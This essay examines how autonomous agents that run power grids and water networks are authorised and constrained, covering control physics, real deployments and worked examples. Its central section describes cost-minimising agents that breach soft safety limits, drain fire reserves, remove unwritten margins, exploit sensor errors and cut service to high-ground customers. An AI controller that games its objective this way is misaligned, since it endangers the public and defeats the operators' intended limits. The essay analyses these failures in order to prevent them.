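# Authority and Audit of Autonomous Agents That Operate Power Grids and Water Networks

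## How power grids and water networks are controlled today

A power grid carries electricity from generators to customers through lines, transformers and switches, and a water network carries treated water through pumps, pipes, valves and tanks. Utilities run both from control rooms, where operators read measurements from equipment that may be a hundred kilometres away and send commands back to it. Engineers call the computers and networks that do this work operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the office computers that handle billing and email.

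Software has issued some of the commands that control power grids and water networks for decades. The spread of agents is more recent. An agent here is software that chooses actions towards a goal and can carry them out without a person triggering them. Connecting one to a pump or a breaker raises the questions of who permits it to act, within what limits, how that permission ends, and how an outsider can later establish what it did. The answers depend on the physics of the system, above all on how long a bad command takes to do harm.

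### One command, from the screen to the equipment

Suppose an operator wants to take a transmission line out of service. She selects a circuit breaker, the heavy switch at the end of the line, on her screen and orders it to open. The order goes to SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system through which a control room reads measurements and sends commands. SCADA sends it over the utility's telecommunications to a small, rugged computer in the substation. Many utilities use a two-step exchange here. The first message selects the breaker, the substation computer replies with the breaker it has selected, and the breaker can open only after a second message. A local controller checks its interlocks, rules that block dangerous sequences of switching, and then energises the coil that releases the breaker. The breaker's contacts separate, and a few seconds later the new status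 appears on her screen.

Commands in a water network follow a similar route, except that the operator may never command a pump directly. Instead, she might raise the target level of a hilltop tank from three metres to four. That target is a setpoint, the value that a piece of equipment must try to hold. SCADA sends it by radio to an industrial computer at the pumping station, which compares it with the measured level, checks that there is water in the suction pipe, and starts the motor. An agent that can write setpoints can therefore start pumps indirectly too.

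The protection system is separate from both routes. It disconnects or shuts down equipment when a physical limit is crossed, whatever the controller commands. A protective relay on a power line has its own current sensors and its own wiring to the breaker, so if a tree falls on the conductors, the relay opens the breaker without a command from the control room. In pumping stations, motor overload relays, relief valves and float switches do the same job.

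Each protection device guards against only a narrow set of problems, though. A relay keeps one line from burning but has no information about whether the neighbouring line can take up the load. The overload relay on a pump motor measures current and does not respond to the chlorine level at the far end of town. Protection will therefore catch some bad commands but miss many others.

### What the grid has to hold steady

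The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. Large generators spin in step, at a speed that produces alternating current of 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in most other places. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes out of the spinning machines and they slow down. In the first moments after a loss of generation the frequency f changes at roughly

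df/dt = −(f₀ / 2H) × (ΔP / S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power, S the total rating of the connected machines, and H a constant that expresses the energy in their rotation as seconds of full output. Take 100 gigawatts of machines with an H of 4 seconds, and let a 2-gigawatt plant drop out. Frequency starts to fall by 0.15 hertz a second. North American grids begin to cut off blocks of customers automatically somewhere around 59.3 to 59.5 hertz, so if nothing else responded there would be three to five seconds left. No operator can do anything useful in that time. Governors, which open a turbine's valves as its speed drops, act first. A central program called automatic generation control then sends new targets to selected plants every few seconds until the frequency is back to normal.

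Voltage is the electrical pressure at a point, and unlike frequency it differs from place to place. Utilities generally hold it within about 5 per cent of nominal at the customer's connection. Voltage that is too high damages insulation and appliances. When it is too low, motors draw more current, which lowers the voltage further and, in the worst case, blacks out a region.

Every line also has a rating, which is the most current it may carry. Heat usually sets this limit, because a hot conductor stretches and sags towards whatever is underneath. Metal takes time to warm, so utilities also set higher emergency ratings for short periods, such as fifteen minutes or a few hours. These give operators time to respond after something has gone wrong.

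Under the N−1 rule, a grid with N elements in service must be able to lose any one of them without overloads, voltage collapse or a cascade of further losses. Suppose two identical parallel lines each carry 60 megawatts, with a normal rating of 100 and an emergency rating of 110. Every measurement is within limits and no alarm sounds, but the grid is already insecure because if one line trips, the other has to carry 120. An agent that read only the present flows would see 40 megawatts of apparent spare capacity on each line and might try to use it.

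Operators therefore have to rely on calculation to keep the network secure. Software uses incomplete and noisy measurements to estimate the network's present condition, called a state estimate, and then simulates the loss of one element after another, typically every few minutes.

Dispatch is the choice of how much each generator produces. In the organised US markets, an optimisation program makes this choice about every five minutes. It minimises the total cost Σ cᵢ(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the output of generator i and cᵢ(pᵢ) is the cost of producing it. Total output must meet demand, each generator must stay between its minimum and maximum output, and line flows must stay within their ratings both now and after any equipment loss on a predefined list.

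### What a water network has to hold steady

Electricity for pumping is one of a water utility's larger running costs, so utilities try to optimise their pump schedules. The electrical power a pump needs is ρgQH/η, where ρ is the density of water, g is gravitational acceleration, Q is the flow, H is the height the water is raised and η is the efficiency. A modest station that raises 100 litres a second by 50 metres at 75 per cent efficiency draws about 65 kilowatts, day and night.

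Tanks let a water utility pump water at one time and supply it at another. The water level changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the tank's floor area. A tank with a 500-square-metre floor that loses 50 litres a second more than it receives falls by 36 centimetres an hour, so an operator who notices a wrong setpoint after an hour has usually lost little. The height of the water also gives the network its pressure, about one bar for every ten metres. If pressure in a main drops too far, dirty groundwater can enter through cracks that normally leak outwards.

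Some damage to a water network can happen in seconds. When a valve closes abruptly, it stops the moving water and sends a pressure wave back along the pipe. The pressure rise, measured as a height of water, is aΔv/g, where a is the speed of the wave (about 1,000 metres a second in a stiff pipe), Δv is the change in the water's speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stopping a flow of one metre a second adds about 100 metres of water, or ten bar, and old mains can burst at less. An agent with permission to close valves can therefore quickly cause damage that an agent with permission only to set tank levels mostly cannot.

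The slowest quantity is the concentration of chlorine, a little of which utilities leave in the water to keep it safe on its way to the tap. It decays roughly as C = C₀e^(−kt), where k is the decay rate and t is the time since treatment, known as the water's age. With a decay rate of 0.5 a day, water that leaves the plant with 1.0 milligram per litre has 0.37 left after two days. Water age grows wherever water sits in a large tank or a dead-end pipe. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026), a software company's account of control experiments in simulation, explains that the acceptable range is narrow because too little chlorine lets harmful microorganisms persist and too much produces byproducts that researchers have linked to cancer and heart disease. The concentration at a given tap also depends on earlier decisions elsewhere in the network, so a dose that looks fine at the plant on Monday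 can be too low at the edge of town on Wednesday.

Typical deadlines, which vary a good deal between systems, run like this:

| Time available | On the grid | In water |
|---|---|---|
| Under a tenth of a second | Relays and breakers clear a short circuit | Motor protection trips on a short circuit |
| Seconds | Governors and generation control hold frequency | Surge valves absorb pressure waves |
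| Minutes | Dispatch runs; operators relieve an overloaded line | Local controllers start pumps and trim doses |
| Hours | Operators start slow power plants | Operators correct tank levels |
| Days and longer | Engineers schedule maintenance outages | Chlorine and water age settle at the network's edge |

The devices in the first two rows have worked for decades without people or anything now sold as AI. The same is true of float switches that start pumps, controllers that dose chlorine in proportion to flow, and distribution-grid schemes that locate a fault, isolate it and reroute the supply. Most of these follow a fixed rule, so they make no choices. The five-minute dispatch program, by contrast, weighs costs against one another and sends its targets to power plants electronically. It is therefore an agent by the definition above, and by far the oldest kind in service.

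### Three kinds of agent

An *optimiser*, such as the one used for dispatch, works from an explicit model, an objective and a list of constraints. If the model of the network is wrong, the answer will be wrong too, but an engineer can still read the objective and constraints the program was given.

A *learned controller* is a function, often a neural network, that developers have fitted to data to turn measurements into commands. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. A learned controller may have no written limits that an engineer could read unless someone adds them outside the learned function.

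A *language model with tools*, the newest of the three, is a text model that can call a list of software functions, such as one that looks up a procedure or calculates power flows. In principle, the list could include a function that opens a breaker. These models are weak at physical calculations. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that they present correct and incorrect numbers in equally confident language, so an operator cannot tell them apart without running the proper tool again. The paper proposes that the model plan and explain while conventional solvers do the computing and a separate check decides which results the operator sees. Even so, the paper's agent for repairing insecure grid states fixed only 17 of 39 test cases, though it cut total violations by about half. That performance is good enough for an assistant, but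 not for an agent that controls breakers.

### What agents may do in real control rooms

In 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operation. The American Public Power Association's summary of the paper said that, after decades of study, research and new products had recently increased rapidly. Two years later, some of those products are in daily use. In transmission control rooms, they read information and recommend actions.

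The best-documented case is the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's transmission grid. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described in 2025 CAISO's pilot of Genie, a language-model tool from the vendor OATI that looks for anomalies in requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance and suggests next steps. Operators make the final decision. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan work for CAISO, so this account comes from CAISO rather than the vendor.

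By 2026 the tool had moved from pilot to production. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro reports on an industry panel at which CAISO presented it. He is an executive at OATI, so his enthusiasm calls for some caution, but he gives concrete figures. CAISO's reliability centre receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night the tool goes through 500 or more next-day requests in under eight minutes, and reviewers still make the decisions. Khuhro doesn't report how often problems are missed, which is the most important omission because an outage approved in error leaves the N−1 calculation starting from a weaker network, and no relay will detect the mistake.

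Other grid organisations draw the line in about the same place:

- ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as decision support and describes language models as supportive tools that lack safety guardrails and a grounding in physics. The uses it lists as current are a forecasting tool and a detector of odd market prices.
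- Duke Energy uses agents to prepare studies of new grid connections. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, its engineers make all final engineering decisions. This is planning work, months or years away from any switch.
- National Grid has signed up for AI "decision support" in its planning and operations, in the words of its supplier Air Space Intelligence (2026).
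- The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' joint research body, does include switching and dispatch in its vision of the future control room, but with manual control authority preserved, as Khuhro relates.

Research systems are further from deployment, and the two tests described here do not use live grids. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* links several language-model agents to established solvers, and its developers report consistently correct results on standard test models of grids. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is trying out operator-support tools with Amazon's cloud division in its own operating centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

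The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to what software controls. In the three examples here, the software starts analyses on its own but does not decide what equipment to switch. Khuhro lists "autonomous agents" among the parts of the CAISO tool, and these start an analysis when an event triggers it. Emerson, which makes control systems for power and water plants, announced five agents for release in autumn 2026 that, as Automation World reports, "work autonomously in the background"; they produce recommendations on alarms, maintenance and badly tuned control loops. An AWS post on "autonomous water management" is about leak monitoring and customer service.

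Closed-loop control, in which software output goes to equipment without a person in between, is already used elsewhere. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings and have begun to come online in recent years. Its estimate that they cut average costs by about 10 per cent comes from a model of one very cold week in Europe. In an older example, Google announced in 2018 that a learned controller was directly adjusting the cooling plant in its data centres, with its operators supervising. An earlier version, two years before, had only made recommendations.

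The clearest cases of AI control in public infrastructure are water treatment plants. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the South Korean state water company completed a pilot of what it calls autonomous operation at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022 and planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024. The American Water Works Association, whose leaders visited the plant, reports that AI runs the major processes there, from inlet valves and chemical dosing to filtration. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, adds real-time pump scheduling to that list. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government is more cautious in its summary, describing human involvement in the calculated dose rates as "minimal" rather than absent, and the plant still has 25 employees working in shifts.

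Drayton Valley, a small town in Alberta, introduced automated control of its water treatment in stages. The University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener* (2020) describes the first stage, a miniature treatment plant inside the real one, where a learned controller could make mistakes without affecting the drinking water. The controller now adjusts chemical dosing at the town's plant automatically through the day. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* says the project has cut chemical use by 13 per cent and the water wasted in cleaning the filters by 15 per cent. Information about the limits on the controller's authority comes mainly from the vendor, RL Core. Its *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* says that the controller changes the setpoints for coagulant, the chemical that makes fine dirt clump together, within guardrails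 that the operators manage.

The remaining evidence is weaker and consists mostly of announcements. RL Core claims a 47 per cent cut in scrubber chemicals at the Canadian utility EPCOR. It also publishes an approving quotation from EPCOR, which is some evidence, though RL Core selected it. The same firm launched a general product for dosing, pumping and aeration in 2026, and operators retain manual control, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. A Korean research institute announced a demonstration of autonomous treatment control in December 2025, as Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports, and Busan Metropolitan City plans such a system for a plant it is rebuilding, with completion due in 2029. In Jammu, in northern India, the "AI-based" panels being installed at 418 tubewells and pumping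 stations monitor the motors and shut them off if they run dry or overload, while engineers switch the motors by phone, according to Daily Excelsior's *AI-based Water Pump Monitoring System launched by PHED Jammu*.

No language model controls pumps in any of these accounts, though at least one vendor leaves open that possibility. Xylem's *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI* says that AI recommends and humans decide, "always". But Informed Infrastructure's *Human-AI integration is redefining digital water management operations*, which quotes a product manager from Xylem's software line, describes agents that ask for human approval before "certain predefined operations". Presumably the agents can carry out other operations without approval, which would contradict Xylem's "always".

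Treatment plants let software act while transmission control rooms do not, probably in part because plant operators have more time to correct a mistake. A coagulant dose works over minutes to hours inside one building, with filters and instruments downstream, whereas the effects of a wrong switching order can spread across a region before anyone has read the alarm. The other reason is that the grid automated its fast decisions long ago by conventional means, leaving the awkward cases to people.

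The water agents are also instructed to consider cost. At Drayton Valley, the goal is to reduce chemical costs while maintaining water quality. Slides from the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2025) describe AI treatment plants that use residual chlorine and temperature to set the chlorine dose, and ozone readings and retention time to set the ozone dose. The plants schedule their filter basins using flows, water levels and the time-of-use electricity tariff.

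## How a cost objective overrides safety limits

Utilities usually set an agent that schedules pumps or power plants to compare plans by cost. A safety bound can be a hard limit, which rules out every plan that crosses it, however much money the plan would save. It can also be a soft penalty, which adds a charge to the cost of any plan that crosses the bound. The agent can then choose such a plan if it saves more than the charge.

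Engineers have good reasons for using soft penalties. An optimiser with only hard limits may find no plan that satisfies them all, and so return no answer when operators badly need one. A learned controller improves by comparing better attempts with worse ones, and a graded penalty gives it more information than a flat prohibition. But an agent that minimises cost will breach a limit whenever the breach saves more than the penalty adds.

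### When a breach is the cheapest plan

For a pumping station, the objective might be to minimise

J = Σ pₜ e uₜ + w s

where pₜ is the price of electricity in hour t, e is the energy needed per cubic metre, uₜ is the volume pumped in that hour, s is the shortfall (how far the stored volume drops below its limit at the lowest point of the day) and w is the penalty per cubic metre of shortfall.

Suppose a town's tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and is full when the expensive hours begin. The town wants 300 of those cubic metres kept in reserve for fighting fires. Customers draw 100 cubic metres an hour, and pumping uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Power costs 0.30 euros per kilowatt-hour during an eight-hour peak and 0.10 euros otherwise, so a cubic metre costs 12 cents to pump in the peak and 4 cents outside it. Here are three plans that all refill the tank before the next peak:

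| Plan | Lowest volume | Electricity per day |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 100 m³ every hour | 1,000 m³ | €160 |
| Pump 100 m³ in total during the peak | 300 m³ | €104 |
| Pump nothing during the peak | 200 m³ | €96 |

Most of the saving is harmless. Running the tank down from full to 300 cubic metres cuts the bill by 56 euros a day, and storage exists for that purpose. Draining another 100 cubic metres saves 8 euros more but takes the water from the fire reserve. The agent does this if the penalty, 100w, is less than 8 euros, so any w below 0.08 euros per cubic metre of shortfall fails to protect the reserve. At 0.07 euros, the penalty is 7 euros and the agent still comes out 1 euro ahead.

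The figure of 0.08 has no connection with the risk of fire. It is the gap between the two electricity prices multiplied by the energy per cubic metre, so it moves with the tariff. An engineer who sets w at 0.10 euros has solved the problem until the peak price rises from 0.30 to 0.40 euros. Skipping a cubic metre of peak pumping then saves 12 cents, and the agent starts to drain the reserve although nobody has touched its software. During the winter storm of February 2021, wholesale power in Texas cost about $9 per kilowatt-hour for several days. A utility paying that price would save roughly $3.60 for each cubic metre it didn't pump, and a penalty forty times the ordinary threshold would still have been too small. (If every utility in a region runs the same sum, their pumps also start in the same cheap hour, which is a separate problem.)

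Making the penalty grow with the square of the shortfall, w₂s², does not prevent a breach, because the penalty for the first few litres is almost zero. The agent keeps drawing water until the added penalty for the next cubic metre equals the saving, which happens where 2w₂s = 0.08. With w₂ at 0.001, the tank ends the peak 40 cubic metres short, and a larger w₂ shrinks the breach without ever removing it. Adding a fixed penalty for any breach can prevent it. In the same example, the best available breach is worth 1.60 euros after the squared penalty, so a fixed penalty above that amount keeps the tank at 300 cubic metres. The squared part is still useful, because a fixed penalty alone stays the same however deep the breach. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for learning agents, combines both parts in a task about adding generators. An agent that exceeds the maximum number in a region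 receives a fixed penalty plus one proportional to the square of the excess.

### A hard limit keeps the reserve but loses the margin

With a hard limit of 300 cubic metres, the agent pumps 100 cubic metres during the peak, and the plan ends at exactly 300. Each cubic metre held above the limit costs 8 cents a day and has no benefit in the objective, so the cheapest permitted plan is exactly at the limit. Economists call the 8 cents the shadow price of the limit, the amount the agent would save if someone relaxed the limit by one cubic metre.

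If demand runs 5 per cent above the forecast, customers take 840 cubic metres during the peak instead of 800. The tank then ends at 260 cubic metres, which is below the limit, even though the agent's plan met it.

Replanning reduces the damage. An agent that reads the level every hour pumps more to replace the missing 5 cubic metres, so only the final hour's error remains and the tank ends at 295. This still breaches the limit, and it happens every day that demand exceeds the forecast. Measurement errors have the same effect. If the level gauge reads 5 per cent high, the tank holds about 286 when the gauge shows 300.

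A cautious operator might have kept 400 cubic metres out of habit, which would have covered all of these errors without anyone noticing them. If she never wrote this practice down, nothing in the agent's instructions preserves the margin, so the agent removes it and reports the result as a saving. Restoring 40 cubic metres of the margin would cover the 5 per cent error in demand without any replanning, at a cost of 3.20 euros a day.

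### Costs outside the objective

An agent can also respect every limit it has and still cause harm that no limit or cost term covers. Water age, for example, is easy to leave out. Suppose two pumping stations feed a town, each through its own tank, and one station uses 10 per cent less electricity. An agent that counts only electricity will send nearly all the water through that station, which lowers the bill and keeps the other station's tank level within its limits. But if water then stays in the other tank for seven days instead of two, the chlorine left in it falls from 37 per cent of the original dose to 3 per cent, assuming a decay rate of 0.5 a day.

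Starting a pump also wears it, because each start heats the motor's windings and strains the couplings. Pumping 100 cubic metres in an hour might use 40 kilowatt-hours. If the electricity price alternates between two levels 2 cents per kilowatt-hour apart, moving that pumping into a cheaper hour saves 80 cents. But if the extra start causes 2 euros of wear on the motor, the utility loses 1.20 euros on each switch, and the loss appears in the maintenance budget years later.

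The objectives in two research papers also leave out water age and pump wear. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) minimises only the cost of electricity, subject to limits on tank levels and pump flows. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) minimises electricity cost, carbon emissions and the gap between the tank's level and a target.

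Unequal service is harder to spot because totals hide it. RAND raises the possibility that an AI system would divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's overall performance. In a water network, lifting a cubic metre by 80 metres takes nearly three times the energy of lifting it by 30, so an agent allowed to reduce pressure wherever that saves the most energy will reduce it for people on high ground. Safety measures can hide unequal service too. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to local power networks, adds up the voltage violations at every point of the network. One street far outside the permitted range can then score the same as ten streets slightly outside it. Setting a separate limit for each street would distinguish the two cases.

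An agent can meet a limit on a sensor reading without meeting the safety goal behind it. A chlorine analyser beside the dosing pump measures the water leaving the plant, but the water must still be safe at the far end of town. If the agent cuts the dose until the analyser reads the minimum allowed, it may leave the last few hundred homes without protection. Optimisation also makes ordinary errors worse. The agent searches for cheap plans, and a plan tends to look cheapest where a gauge or model makes conditions look better than they are, so the agent tends to choose plans that depend on those errors.

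An agent with a short planning horizon uses up its storage by the end of the plan. Suppose the agent running the tank with the hard limit of 300 plans 24 hours from the start of the peak, with no requirement for the final level. Refilling the tank overnight would cost 28 euros and bring no benefit within those 24 hours, so the agent leaves the level at 300. The first day costs 76 euros instead of 104. But the next peak begins with no usable storage, so the station must pump all 800 cubic metres at the peak price, and every following day costs 160 euros. The town also loses its buffer, because a pump failure would draw on the fire reserve from the first minute. One fix is to require the tank to be as full at the end of the plan as at the start. Another is to make a new 24-hour plan every hour and carry out only its first step, so that the plan always includes the next peak. Ürkmez and colleagues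 do this, and they also apply the tank limits to the final hour of each plan.

Suppose a fire during the hours when the tank is short would cause 5 million euros of extra damage. Draining the reserve saves 8 euros a day, which breaks even if such a fire occurs on 1.6 days in a million, or about once in 1,700 years. If such fires are more frequent, draining it loses money on average. But a learned controller that trains on a few thousand simulated days will almost certainly never encounter one, so in its training data the reserve only adds cost.

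### Flint's change of water source

People made the same trade, without any AI, in Flint, Michigan. Flint had bought treated water from Detroit since 1967, but in April 2014 it began treating water from the Flint River until a new regional supply was ready. Emergency managers ran the city at the time, and the state's governor had told them to improve its finances. They opposed the switch at first but eventually carried it out to save money, according to *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018), an audit by the US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General. Detroit's water had contained an additive that coats pipes to prevent corrosion. Flint's treatment process included no substitute, so lead could leach from the pipes into the water of nearly 100,000 people.

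In October 2014, members of the governor's staff suggested that Flint return to Detroit's water. The governor-appointed Flint Water Advisory Task Force's *Final Report* (2016) found that the state disregarded the suggestion because of the cost and repeated assurances that the water was safe. In April 2015, the terms of an emergency state loan effectively barred the city from switching back without the state's approval. In effect, the state treated the budget as a hard limit that took priority over water quality.

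Michigan Public's *Experts say Flint should return to Detroit water* (October 2015) reported that city officials estimated returning would cost more than $1 million a month. The city returned that same month. By the time of the 2018 audit, the EPA and Michigan had spent more than $400 million on the crisis. That would pay for roughly 33 years of Detroit water at $1 million a month, and it doesn't include the harm to the people who drank lead-contaminated water.

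The official measurement allowed the problem to stay hidden. Under the federal rule, a utility had to act if the 90th percentile of its tap samples exceeded 15 parts of lead per billion. Up to a tenth of the samples could therefore exceed that level by any amount, and the result depended heavily on which homes the utility chose. The task force found that Flint's staff did not identify the homes with lead service lines, take enough samples from high-risk homes or follow the prescribed sampling methods. Residents' groups alleged in a federal lawsuit that the utility also told people to run their taps for five minutes the night before sampling, which would lower the readings. *Tracking reduction of water lead levels in two homes* reports a 90th percentile of 26.8 parts per billion in the samples that Virginia Tech researchers took in August 2015.

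Cost explains why the managers chose the river and were slow to leave it, though not everything that went wrong. The task force assigned primary responsibility to the state's environment department, which misread the federal rule, and the EPA audit adds that the department advised Flint to delay corrosion control. According to Bridge Michigan's *Flint report offers damning verdict state emergency manager law*, the managers focused too narrowly on the savings. They had a financial goal, and the savings appeared in the accounts every month, while the damage came later and affected other people. An agent with a cost objective is in the same position, but it makes such choices every few minutes.

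### Hard limits with a margin, tested on a town's pumps

The simplest remedy is to keep the hard limit and give the agent a stricter one than the utility needs. Ürkmez and colleagues tested this on a simplified model of the water network in Randers, a Danish town of about 64,000 people. The controllers ran two pumping stations that supply three tanks, and were instructed to keep every tank at least half full for emergencies. Each controller made a new 24-hour plan every hour for 100 simulated days.

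The plain controller planned as if its forecasts were exact. The tightened one moved each tank limit inwards by the largest error the researchers expected. The robust one chose a rule for adjusting the pumps in response to past forecast errors, uⱼ = vⱼ + Σ Mⱼₖwₖ, where vⱼ is the basic schedule, wₖ is the error in an earlier hour k and Mⱼₖ is the size of the correction. It accepted only schedules that kept the tanks within limits for every combination of errors in an assumed range.

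| Simulated errors | Plain | Tightened | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | €387 a day, 391 breaches | €408, none | €421, none |
| Pushing the tanks in opposite directions | €633, 1,160 | €664, none | €583, none |
| Opposite and at maximum size | €768, 2,266 | €765, 2,088 | €692, none |
| Random, with demand errors of up to 10% of the maximum | €395, 378 | €422, none | €457, none |
| Opposite, with the same demand errors | €769, 2,214 | €769, 1,769 | €705, 17 |
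| Maximum, with the same demand errors | €765, 2,298 | €759, 2,240 | €755, 2,068 |

In the random case, the plain controller saved about 21 euros a day, or 5 per cent, but caused nearly four breaches a day, a saving of about 5 euros per breach. That is very little compared with half a town's emergency water, and it suggests that a sensible margin costs little in pump scheduling. The robust method cost more than simple tightening on ordinary days but performed much better on bad ones, because it kept the tanks away from their limits in advance, while the other methods let both tanks approach their limits at the same time.

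The simulation made the task easier for all three controllers, though. It ran on the same simplified equations that they used for planning, with a single sequence of errors for each level of difficulty, so it included no burst mains or failed pumps. Every method failed in the last row because the pumps didn't have the capacity to keep both tanks within bounds, which no software limit can fix.

### A strict order when the limits conflict

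Failures like this can leave an agent with no way to keep all its limits. If the pump in the first example stops for the entire peak, the tank will end at 200 cubic metres under any plan, and an optimiser with a hard minimum of 300 cubic metres will return no solution. Ürkmez and colleagues used soft limits with a linear penalty in the controllers that might face this problem, which again raises the question of how large the penalty must be.

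A strict order of objectives prevents cost from overriding safety limits. The agent first minimises the shortfall s in the water reserve, then chooses the cheapest plan that achieves this minimum. It therefore never accepts a larger shortfall to reduce electricity costs, and it can still produce a plan when some shortfall is unavoidable. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) applies a version of this to cooling equipment at an Australian university. It ranks the constraints and gives the learner a large negative reward for the highest-ranking one it violates. Once the learner satisfies that constraint, it moves on to the next. The order is looser here than in an optimiser, because the learner still maximises a single total reward and may accept a small chance of a large negative reward.

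Strict ordering doesn't restore the margin, since a plan that ends at exactly 300 ranks as high on safety as one that ends at 400. Someone must also decide whether the fire reserve comes before the minimum pressure on the hill, and that should be the utility rather than whoever writes the code.

### Security-constrained dispatch

Grid operators have long had a way of building margin into the limits themselves. Engineers call the dispatch described earlier security-constrained, because its line limits must also hold after any loss on the prepared list. For each line ℓ and each possible loss k, the program requires

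|fℓ + Dℓₖ fₖ| ≤ Fℓ

where fℓ and fₖ are the present flows, Dℓₖ is the share of line k's flow that would move to line ℓ, and Fℓ is line ℓ's emergency rating.

The two parallel lines in the earlier example each have a normal rating of 100 megawatts and an emergency rating of 110. A city at the far end needs 180 megawatts. Remote power costs 30 euros per megawatt-hour and local power costs 50. Plain dispatch imports all 180 megawatts, 90 on each line, which keeps both lines within their normal ratings. But if one line trips, the other has to carry all 180, which exceeds its emergency rating. Security-constrained dispatch imports only 110 megawatts, which either line could carry alone in an emergency, and buys the other 70 locally for an extra 1,400 euros an hour. Because this calculation shows why the margin is needed and how large it must be, a manager looking for savings can't dismiss it as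 excessive caution.

These limits protect the grid only against the failures on the list. Two losses at once, or a line that the model rates too generously, can still overload it. Market operators also need an answer every five minutes, so their programs allow a line limit to be exceeded at a penalty price, commonly hundreds or thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour. That price is far above ordinary fuel costs, so exceeding a limit is seldom the cheaper option, but the program will do it when it is.

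### Constrained reinforcement learning

Learned controllers pose a harder problem because nobody writes down their decisions as equations. Some limits are still easy to enforce, and in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* the software clips any command that exceeds what a battery or generator can do. Clipping doesn't work for voltages and line flows, which depend on the whole network and are known only after a power flow calculation.

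For these, researchers use constrained reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a budget for breaches. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where cₜ is the size of the breach at step t, γ is a factor of at most one that gives later steps less weight, and d is the budget. The training software charges the agent λ for each unit of breach and adjusts λ as it goes, typically by

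λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where C is the total breach in recent runs and η is a small step size. If the agent exceeds the budget, breaches become more expensive. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) uses an adaptive charge of this kind in place of a fixed penalty. In the tank example, λ would climb past 0.08 euros without anyone having to work out that figure.

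However, the budget applies to an average, so an allowance of 10 cubic metres of shortfall a day also permits a tank to have no shortfall for 29 days and lose its whole reserve of 300 cubic metres on the thirtieth. The adjustment takes place during training, so a later change in tariff can make the learned behaviour unsafe again. Adding different breaches together weakens the limits further. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* combines voltage violations, overloads and failed power-flow calculations into one weighted cost, so smaller voltage violations can offset a worse line overload.

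The clearest measurements come from *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated grid problems for reinforcement learning. In one task, a learner decides every half hour for a day which of 54 generators to run and how much power each should produce, using a standard 118-node test network and British demand data. The researchers trained each learner five times from different random starting points. A learner trained only to minimise cost ran the grid for £1.58 million a day, but overloaded lines in 36 per cent of the evaluations and fell short of reserves in 7 per cent. A constrained learner with a separate adaptive penalty for each type of breach ran the grid for £3.50 million a day, overloaded lines in 6 per cent of the evaluations and had no reserve shortfalls.

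The difference of £1.92 million a day is not the price of safety, because no operator could run the grid in the cheaper way. Keeping every generator switched on, a crude way to stay safe, cost £4.34 million. The constrained learner cost £3.50 million, 19 per cent less. Pan and colleagues compared the learners with simple rules like this one and not with a security-constrained optimiser, so whether £3.50 million is a good price remains open.

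The constrained learner's remaining 6 per cent overload rate matters more, because a controller that overloads lines that often in good conditions can't be the last safeguard on a real grid. When the researchers cut the line ratings to 85 per cent of their normal values, the rate rose to 16 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the cost-only learner. With 15 per cent more demand, the rates were 9 and 41 per cent. Reserves held in both tests. The controller needs a separate check on each command before it reaches the equipment.

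Some published results look better than this but need careful reading. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports voltage violation ratios near zero on the great majority of days on a 36-node network, compared with spikes above 0.3 without control. But those days come from the weeks in which the learned strategy performed best, and the only baseline is no control at all. The result shows that the method can work but gives little idea of how often it fails.

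### Measures of the worst days

If averages hide disasters, an obvious remedy is to limit something other than the average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5 per cent of days. For a loss X and a confidence level α it equals

min over z of { z + E[max(0, X − z)] / (1 − α) }

Suppose a tank has no shortfall on 95 days out of 100 and is 100 cubic metres short on the other five. The average shortfall is 5 cubic metres, which is within a limit of 10. The CVaR at the 95 per cent level averages only the worst five days, so it is 100 and exceeds the limit. The agent then has to reduce the shortfalls on those days and can't offset them with good days. But CVaR covers only the bad days that are in the data. The worst 1 per cent of 1,000 simulated days is ten days, and a fire that comes once in a generation is probably not among them.

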